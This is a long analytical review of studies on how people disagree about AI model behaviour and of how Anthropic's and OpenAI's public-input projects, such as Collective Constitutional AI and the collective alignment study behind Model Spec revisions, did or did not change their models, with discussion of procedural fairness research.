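Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. In late 2023, most of them held six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, they wrote the opening message and rated up to four replies, each from a different model, on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

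In a questionnaire beforehand, participants largely agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful. Their average scores for these qualities were 86 to 89 out of 100, with little spread. They disagreed much more about the importance of alignment with values, which averaged 54.

In the American sample, the most popular of the 21 models was the first choice in only 45 per cent of the comparisons that included it. Each comparison had four models, so a model picked at random would come first 25 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one model to satisfy everyone. But a model can lose for reasons that have little to do with values. Participants gave higher scores to longer replies, for example, and lower scores to refusals.

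Participants were also judging answers to different questions, so the researchers compared people who had opened with almost the same message, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Their preferences still differed, although they had not all seen the same replies.

### An "illusion of consensus"

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the instructions from PRISM's participants by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people asked for, at 49 per cent. The table shows, for each of five values, how many of the 1,500 participants asked for it, rejected it or had mixed feelings.

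| Quality | Asked for it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

People openly disagreed about human-like behaviour and guardrails. Some wanted a model to comfort them like a friend, while others found that creepy. Some wanted it to withhold harmful material, and others called this censorship.

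Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that the agreement on truthfulness is partly an "illusion of consensus", because people meant different things by it. Some wanted plain facts, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted the model to follow expert consensus. A few wanted it to state unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. These definitions can lead to different answers about vaccine safety, for example.

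The evidence for this is suggestive, but it doesn't show how often the definitions conflict in practice. A model can often report the expert consensus, cite its sources and describe the main objections in one answer. The instructions averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. The low percentages for most values are therefore weak evidence of disagreement. The rejections are better evidence, and most of them concern a few qualities.

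### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 adults for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a request for help talking to one's mother. Everyone who saw a given request chose between the same four short replies.

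Most of the requests tested one of two differences in values. One was between traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and secular values. The other was between "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, and "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and having a say in decisions. Of the four replies, two leaned towards opposite ends of the difference being tested, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama model.

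People's scores clustered around the balanced position, but in every country a substantial share of people favoured each combination of the two sets of values. The models varied much less. When 21 of them answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Some of the spread among people could come from those who didn't mind which reply they got. Each person saw roughly seven requests for each difference in values. Someone who picked at random between replies scored 0, 0.5 and 1 on seven requests would have about a one in four chance of averaging below 0.3 or above 0.7, which would look like a definite leaning. The survey shows that people choose differently, but we can't tell from the spread of scores how much they care.

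Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons.

### CoVal

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset, to find out which standards lay behind people's choices. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, as part of the same project in which OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec. Each person ranked four replies to each of up to 20 invented prompts. They then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

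The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict, because it is meant to record the range of opinion. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Two criteria with positive average ratings could hardly both be met in a single reply. One was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and the other was that it should include relevant Islamic context.

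The core version is meant to describe a reply that a model could give. With help from language models, the researchers merged equivalent criteria, then kept up to four with the highest average ratings that a single reply could meet together. For the polygyny question, the core version includes a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but neither of the criteria about religion. This selection is itself an aggregation rule, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often favours the dominant views in their sample.

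To test whether the criteria predicted people's preferences, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. The researchers scored each reply by how well it met the criteria. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one for each prompt, the scores agreed with the combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. Guessing would get 50 per cent on either measure.

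The second figure is higher because combining the rankings removes the minority's choices. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the more popular reply in every pair, and the scores rank that reply higher in three pairs out of four. The scores then match the majority 75 per cent of the time. But they match 70 per cent of individual choices in those three pairs and only 30 per cent in the fourth, an average of 60 per cent. Even scores that always matched the majority would go against 30 per cent of individual choices.

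The 75 per cent figure also doesn't show who is in the minority. The people who lose could change from prompt to prompt, or the same people could lose nearly every time, which would be much harder to justify to them. The figure isn't a general measure of how well the criteria capture opinion either. For the original four replies, the full version matched the crowd only 61 per cent of the time and the core 58 per cent, although Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of replies are not easy to compare.

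### Telling disagreement from noise

Two people can choose different replies without disagreeing about values, since one of them may have misread a reply, clicked carelessly or changed her mind. Experts also differ over ordinary questions of quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed about 71 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 58 per cent of the pairs. The 71 per cent figure is close to the rate among InstructGPT's annotators, so a disagreement rate of a quarter or more needn't reflect a conflict of values.

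The time people spend on ratings sometimes shows that they are being careless. In a small study in *ProactBench* (2026), raters preferred one type of reply about 80 per cent of the time, but one person preferred it only 20 per cent of the time. This rater typically spent 20 seconds on each comparison, although the researchers thought careful reading took at least 60. But random clicking would give a figure nearer 50 per cent, so this person may have had a real preference, such as for shorter replies, and applied it hastily. A developer that discards the ratings of everyone who is fast or unusual could therefore lose some real disagreement.

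People may also misjudge the facts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found two cases where the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Such a choice doesn't show that the user values truth less than others do. Another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. That disagreement is partly about whom to trust, so a correction might not end it.

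Discussion or a second look can clear up misunderstandings. The raters in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) first scored arguments without seeing one another's scores, and later narrowed the vast majority of their large disagreements. But they were judging the quality of arguments, and people with opposed views on abortion might not move closer.

Asking the same people twice can expose mistakes as well as indifference. If everyone in one group prefers reply A but picks B by accident 20 per cent of the time, two members will agree in 68 per cent of comparisons. If 80 per cent of another group firmly prefer A and 20 per cent firmly prefer B, two members will agree just as often. Asking more people once each can't distinguish the two groups. But if each person judges the same pair twice, people in the first group will repeat their choice only 68 per cent of the time, while those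 in the second will always repeat it.

Having people rate the same things again after a longer gap can show whether their opinions last. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months. Most changes were to a neighbouring score, and the researchers thought the annotator had become more sensitive to errors. One person's ratings of images are little evidence of how stable people's views on chatbots are, but a developer could use the same method to find out.

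People's reasons can help explain their choices. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example in which a user writes a nonsense sentence and two replies ask for clarification. An annotator preferred the longer reply because she thought the shorter one was dismissive in asking the user to rephrase "in English". Without her explanation, her choice might have suggested a taste for detail. Reasons also need interpretation. When two researchers independently sorted a sample of the PRISM instructions by value, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some apparent differences between participants may therefore come from the sorting.

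### Country, politics or neither

Across these studies, people mostly agree that a model should be accurate, useful and polite, and that it shouldn't push its own opinions. They disagree more about how human it should seem, when it should refuse, and whether it should take a stance or stay balanced. Hitzig and colleagues also report conflicts between warmth and directness.

For everyday requests, these differences don't follow national borders closely. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each of the five countries they studied, but that the distributions were strikingly similar across countries. They suggest this is because the requests were not political. For requests like these, giving each country its own default would leave most of the disagreement unresolved, because it is between people in the same country.

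Country matters more for general opinions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. Country explained about as much of the variation in how closely people matched the models as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. The two together explained substantially more than either alone. But this doesn't directly measure how much people disagree with each other, because two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions.

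PRISM also contains some regional differences. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia, but rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy. In the written instructions, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for a friendly or caring model, and that people with graduate degrees were 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. They tested many differences without predicting them in advance, so some may be due to chance.

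There is less evidence on politics, partly because PRISM's demographic questions didn't cover party. Some people who objected to guardrails complained of political correctness, which suggests a political divide on that subject. Some participants complained of bias towards a "woke/liberal" viewpoint, and others of bias towards a white, male, Eurocentric one. It is less clear that views on human-like behaviour would follow party lines, so a developer that consulted equal numbers from each party could still miss that dispute.

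### How the choice of prompts affects the results

None of these studies used a random sample of what people ask chatbots. PRISM asked for two thirds of the conversations to be about values or controversies. OpenAI built the CoVal prompts around parts of its Model Spec that it considered open to dispute, and had a model write replies from different viewpoints. These choices make disagreement easier to study but also make it look more common than it is in ordinary use.

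The average level of disagreement in a dataset can depend heavily on how many of its prompts are contested. If 40 per cent of people choose the less popular reply on contested prompts and 10 per cent do so on the rest, an average of 25 per cent will choose it in a dataset where half the prompts are contested. If only 5 per cent of real conversations are contested, the average in ordinary use will be 11.5 per cent.

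Uncontroversial prompts and similar replies can hide disagreement. Someone who wants religious comfort after a death can't express that preference if all four replies are secular. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies independently, between 60 and 80 per cent of the sets contained no reply that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards survival values. Asking a model to write four replies together, representing diverse values, produced more variety. Their survey therefore paired everyday requests with deliberately contrasting replies. It shows how people divide when they have a real choice, but not how often ordinary replies give them one.

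Everyday prompts also rarely raise questions about serious harm. *Beyond Preferences* compared annotators' reasons for choosing replies in an ordinary dataset with the general instructions in PRISM. The reasons mostly concerned directness and correct answers, while the instructions mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. People comparing two harmless replies may not mention the danger that worries them most about AI.

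To estimate how often people would disagree about its own model's replies, a developer could draw conversations at random and ask a varied group of people to judge contrasting replies to each, repeating some of the judgements. It would also need to ask how much each choice matters, and to whom. Requests for eviction letters may be a tiny share of all conversations, but a tenant can lose her home because of one letter.

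## Whether public input changes the model

Measuring people's disagreements affects a model only if its developer acts on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules drawn from the answers, and OpenAI used them to revise its written specification. How much the public decided depends on who made the choices at each step, from recruiting the participants to approving the final text.

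### A constitution made from votes

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, on a constitution based on public opinion. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), from both organisations, describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match for race. The researchers also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have improved the answers, but it left out people who may still be affected by the technology.

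Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. People in the pilots had been unsure what to write, so the researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

The researchers then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model couldn't report anything and a new constitution wouldn't change that. That is true, but the statement also expressed a view about what kind of system Anthropic should build, and the process had no way to consider such views.

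To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis's software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the score for each statement was roughly

share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has four times as many members as group B. If everyone in group A and half of group B agree with a statement, the statement has 90 per cent support overall but scores 0.5. A statement that 86 per cent of each group agree with scores about 0.74, so it ranks higher despite having less overall support. The score resembles the Nash product, except that the smaller group counts as much as the larger one.

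Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two texts to be comparable, and they thought training was more likely to work with a text of similar length. This set the cutoff score at 0.723. A statement could pass only if at least 72 per cent of each group agreed with it, or about 85 per cent if the groups agreed equally.

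Such a high pass mark stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it also keeps contested questions out of the constitution. If the groups had disagreed about whether a model should advise teenagers about drugs, neither answer would have passed, and the model's behaviour would have depended on its more general principles and its earlier training. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and say these trade-offs need much more human input.

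Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. For the median statement, the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. But most people can agree that a model should be honest or respectful without agreeing on what it should say about abortion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour.

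After the vote, the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people merged the statements independently, then settled their differences by consensus. So the public supplied most of the ideas and the votes, while the researchers chose the participants, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the final wording.

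### What the public's model did differently

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, which drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public text put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities. It mostly described good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution, using the same data and settings. They tested both models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and paid people to compare the models' replies.

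| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, with an existing Claude model set at zero. The 22-point difference in harmlessness is only just statistically significant, and would mean people chose one model's reply over the other's about 53 per cent of the time. It isn't clear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their results table.

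The models differed more clearly on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it isn't given enough information to answer a question. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race, religion and disability. The improvement was especially large for disability, and the researchers suggest that the public's concern with accessibility may explain this.

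Another test compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model matched every political group slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Using public input therefore made the model's answers less like the public's, which makes sense if people want a model to stay neutral on politics rather than agree with them.

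The public model was more likely to answer contentious questions that evidence could settle. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers designed such prompts to bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary users would notice them.

These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but they do not show that the public's values caused every difference, because the two constitutions also differed in form. Anthropic's repeated some ideas, using the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers had removed repetitions from the public one. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

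The public model was built for research, not to replace Claude. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution to train a model it released. In its more recent constitution, Anthropic invites feedback, but the company decides what to do with it.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to try different methods. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes how a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to receive $100,000 each.

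Collective Dialogues looked for guidelines that people on opposing sides would support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, among Republicans and among independents. But a few people in each session thought it was always wrong to stop a model from answering certain questions, and majority votes produced results they strongly opposed.

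Other teams ran into practical problems. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey could soon be outdated. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition software worked poorly in local languages. In January 2024 OpenAI announced it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to collect public input and use it to shape its models.

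OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares the rankings that OpenAI collected for CoVal with the Model Spec. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Instead, they ranked four replies to each of the prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained their choices.

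OpenAI gave its GPT-5 Thinking model the Model Spec and had it rank the same replies by how well they followed the text. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

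The 80 per cent figure is a less direct measure of support for the Model Spec than it seems. A participant may prefer the same reply as the ranker for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's rule. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the text. Its rankings might therefore match people's preferences even where the Model Spec gives little guidance. Having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec would help show how much of the agreement comes from the document.

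### From disagreements to new wording

OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the cases where participants disagreed with the ranker and suggested changes. The ranker then ranked the replies again using each revised text, and OpenAI selected the changes that brought the ranker's results closer to the participants' rankings.

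In the other method, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote proposals. A model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But no researcher could read every explanation if OpenAI surveyed millions of people.

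Another weakness of the automated method is that the ranker both identifies the gaps and tests the solutions, so a change can score well because of how one model processes a sentence. OpenAI says the results may differ with another model. It also says people may find so many automated steps hard to interpret, which could make the process less legitimate.

Staff then reviewed the proposals, considering the participants' preferences alongside OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the data couldn't show, such as large-scale manipulation. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where the Model Spec's principles already supported what participants wanted, from changes to the principles. It said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its chain of command.

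OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes three outcomes.

| Participants' preference | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
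| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and product work on safeguards |

LLMBase, a website that also summarised the study, gives the same account of these decisions. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", as long as it didn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new text lets models write political content for a broad or unspecified audience about any topic, politician, party or campaign. Under this wording, a model could write the residents' leaflet against closing a road, but not a version that exploited the fears of elderly residents in particular.

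So the change OpenAI adopted clarified a permission it had already given. According to OwnYourAI, allowing erotica for adults also matched a position OpenAI already held. On tailored political content, participants wanted something OpenAI opposed, and the company kept its rule. These three cases don't cover every proposal, but none of them shows the public persuading OpenAI to give up a principle.

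The refusal may still have been right. Participants compared the replies to one prompt at a time, and someone who likes a message tailored to her own concerns may not have thought about a campaign sending millions of them. OpenAI makes this point itself, and adds that participants who favoured erotica hadn't considered children's safety or emotional dependence on a model. But OpenAI designed the study, so it could have described these risks to participants and asked what they thought of the proposed rule.

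OpenAI also acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals. This matters because the study inferred general rules from rankings of particular replies, and several rules can fit the same rankings. A person who preferred a reply criticising one politician might want models to write attacks on any politician, or might have found that reply better argued. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

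### Tracing the changes

At least some of the changes reached the published Model Spec. OpenAI updated it on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after reporting the study, and credited the collective alignment process with "several other improvements" in the release notes.

Another passage may reflect the study. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. One of its examples is a remark that everyone might be better off if the speaker went away. This closely matches the concern the researcher had identified. But OpenAI was also taking advice from mental health experts at the time, so the passage could have come from them.

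OpenAI has also kept the refusal of tailored political content. Its rules for political campaigns prohibit individualised or segmented messages, even if a person reviews each one before the campaign sends it.

Changing the Model Spec does not by itself change a model. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that training may lag behind the text, and that models may not behave as intended even after training. To show that the public had changed a model's behaviour, OpenAI would have to test models from before and after the update on the relevant prompts, preferably with the original participants judging the replies. Anthropic's experiment came closer to this because the researchers compared two trained models, though only one clause is known to have been used beyond the experiment.

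OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment. It listed public feedback as one of four regular sources of updates to the Model Spec, along with problems found internally, changes in safety policy, and new capabilities and products.

### Advice and binding power

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for describing how much power an organisation has handed over. They base it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to a case in which a company asks the public whether its model may write tailored political messages.

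| Level | What the public process does | What happens if the public says yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company doesn't ask and makes its own rule |
| 1 | Informs the company | The company interprets the answer and decides whether to act on it |
| 2 | Writes a specific rule | The rule takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method or on grounds fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The rule takes effect if it is feasible and within the agreed subject |
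| 4 | Also starts automatically under set conditions | The company must hold the process, for example before each release, and follow the result |
| 5 | Also governs when and how such processes happen | Public bodies that check one another can reopen the question themselves |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1, because the public informed Anthropic's work without controlling it. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the statements, and level 3 if Anthropic had made a binding promise to adopt the result. By the same definitions, OpenAI's study was also at level 1, since the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and could reject any proposal and give its reasons afterwards.

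The levels measure how much power a process has, not how good it is. The Oversight Board regularly reviews decisions about individual posts on Meta's social media platforms, and its rulings are binding, so Ovadya and colleagues place that work at level 4. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative, but they only inform the company, so they are at level 1.

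Giving participants more power isn't always an improvement. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a poor decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if an organised group can manipulate the process. OpenAI's study would have been a weak basis for a binding decision on political targeting, because nobody had asked participants to consider the effect on elections.

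This argument supports asking better questions, but it is a weak reason to keep the public at level 1 permanently. A company could present a draft rule to a representative group, have experts explain the risks and give the group time to discuss it. It could then accept the group's rule unless the rule was illegal, technically impossible or seriously dangerous in a way specified in advance. The company could still block a disastrous rule, but it could no longer reject one just because it preferred another.

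Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, people can't easily avoid its effects, and those effects are large enough to justify the effort. Political targeting meets all three conditions.

### Consultation for show

Critics of public consultation argue that it can make a company look democratic without giving anybody else power. Writers on AI often trace this criticism to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on citizen participation. In Mushkani's summary, participation becomes tokenistic when an organisation consults people after settling the core decisions. He contrasts supplying data with having "procedural standing", the ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system.

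By this standard, participants in both studies mostly supplied data. Participants in Anthropic's study could propose principles, which gave them some control over the agenda, but they couldn't require the company to use the result. OpenAI's staff selected the prompts that its participants responded to, and the company described no way to appeal when it refused a proposal. Neither process let participants decide whether to release a model or what to build next. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that work like theirs could distract from these larger decisions.

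Taking part may also increase people's confidence more than their influence justifies. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people who had discussed an AI policy question became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. That is encouraging if a company acts on what they say, but a company that ignored them might benefit from the same increase in confidence. A company therefore can't rebut the charge of tokenism by showing that participants enjoyed the experience.

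One reply is that advice can improve decisions even when nobody has to follow it. The public constitution emphasized accessibility more than Anthropic's staff had, and the model trained on it showed less bias about disability. In OpenAI's study, participants' explanations drew attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. A company that consulted nobody could have missed either point.

Public input can also reveal when a company has refused a change that people wanted. Before OpenAI's study, someone who disliked the limits on tailored political content could only guess how many people agreed with her. Now she can point out that many participants wanted looser limits, and she can dispute the company's stated reason for keeping them. OpenAI and the Anthropic researchers both published data from their studies, so outsiders can check whether the companies' summaries are fair. A company that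 consults the public in secret, or reports only the proposals it adopted, doesn't give critics this evidence.

These replies show that advisory processes can be worth running, but not that they give the public a share in the decision. OpenAI's red-line principles say that humanity should be in control of how AI behaviour is shaped, and a process that the company can overrule for any reason falls well short of that. It is fairest to say that in both studies the public advised and the companies decided. A company that says so plainly isn't deceiving the public, but people affected by a contested rule may still object that it asked only for advice.

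## Whether people accept decisions that go against them

Some people will lose however a developer divides the power to decide. Several arguments for a fair process assume that these people will put up with a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s, mostly in studies of courts, the police and employers. A few recent experiments involve AI.

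### The effect of having a say

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) trace much of this research to a 1975 book by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who distinguished two kinds of influence over a decision. People have process control if they can present their case beforehand, and decision control if they have a say in the decision itself. In the dispute over campaign leaflets, the residents have process control if the developer hears their evidence, and decision control if they can vote on the rule.

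Being heard can make a procedure seem fairer to people even when it can't change the decision. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this by giving students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after the experimenter had announced it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

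People therefore seem to value being heard for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect. The result also means an organisation can make a process feel fairer without giving anyone influence.

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. He found that those who thought the procedures were fair were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and that people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. Interviews can't fully separate cause from effect, since a driver may call a hearing fair because he escaped a fine.

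Fair procedures also improve people's opinion of an institution more than their opinion of a particular result. In a 1985 study by Tyler and two colleagues, the fairness of the outcome explained almost twice as much of the variation in people's satisfaction with it as the fairness of the procedure did. If the same is true of AI, a fair process might leave losers trusting the developer but still disliking the default.

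### Moral conviction

The effect of procedure is weaker when people think only one outcome is morally right. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, call such a stand a "moral mandate". Their participants read newspaper-style accounts of a murder case. People with a clear view of what justice required judged the outcome fair only if it matched that view. Procedural fairness mattered more to people who had no clear view of the just outcome.

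Tyler and Jaime Napier questioned in 2008 whether moral convictions override procedure. Part of the dispute is about when researchers should ask people how fair a procedure is. Someone who hates a verdict may decide afterwards that the trial was unfair, which makes procedure look more important than it was. Defenders of Skitka's finding replied that when people have strong moral convictions, how fair they thought the procedure was before the decision has little or no effect on whether they accept the result.

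Some disputes about model behaviour are moral, and others are matters of preference. Few people think it is immoral for a chatbot to use too many bullet points, so a fair process could probably settle that dispute. But suppose a fair process allows chatbots to give teenagers advice about drugs. A parent whose religion forbids such advice might still reject the decision, while a neighbour who mildly prefers a refusal, but doesn't see it as a question of right and wrong, might accept it. A developer would therefore need to ask people how they see an issue instead of guessing from the topic.

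This complicates the proposal to leave most choices to users and decide only the remaining limits collectively. Those limits concern the questions people are most likely to see in moral terms, so they may be least willing to accept the results of a fair process where such a process is most needed.

### Choosing a principle before knowing who loses

People who resist a result because it hurts them might accept it more readily if they choose the principle before they know whom it will hurt. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports five online experiments on this idea, with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, and some positions in the group had far more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the players in the worst positions or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in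 the best positions.

Each participant chose the assistant's principle, either knowing their own position or behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid it. The other three players were computer programs, but participants learned this beforehand only in the fourth study.

| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
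| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. For example, a ratio of 2.6 would raise the share choosing that principle from 50 to 72 per cent. The estimate from the first study is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 37.6. The null result in the fifth study suggests that the veil works less well when nobody describes the principles in words.

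The researchers then gave each participant a new position and asked which principle they would want in another, hypothetical round. Some had gained from their principle but would now lose by it. Among these participants in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their position. But among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, only 29 per cent of those who chose behind the veil and 33 per cent of those who knew their position kept their choice.

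The gap between 66 and 30 per cent may overstate how much the veil commits people to a principle. Many of those who knew they were in a poor position probably chose to help the worst-off because it benefited them, so they had no reason to keep the principle once it stopped benefiting them. People behind the veil couldn't have chosen it for that reason, so the groups differed in their motives as well as in what they had experienced.

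Participants were also deciding whether to stick to their own choice. Nobody had outvoted them, and no money was at stake in the second round. The experiments suggest that some people will accept a loss under a principle they chose impartially, but a user who loses a dispute over a model's default usually hasn't chosen any principle.

### The Habermas Machine

Another approach is to look for a position that fewer people reject. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. They asked small groups, usually of five, questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

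Each group member privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule that prevents similar statements from splitting the vote. Members then ranked the top statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote.

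In a comparison of 75 groups, members preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

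Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to each side. They used software that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement. With the majority's opinions at 0 and the minority's at 1, the first statements averaged about 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group. After members criticized these statements, the revised versions averaged about 0.36, so the minority's objections changed the text. Groups usually preferred the revised version.

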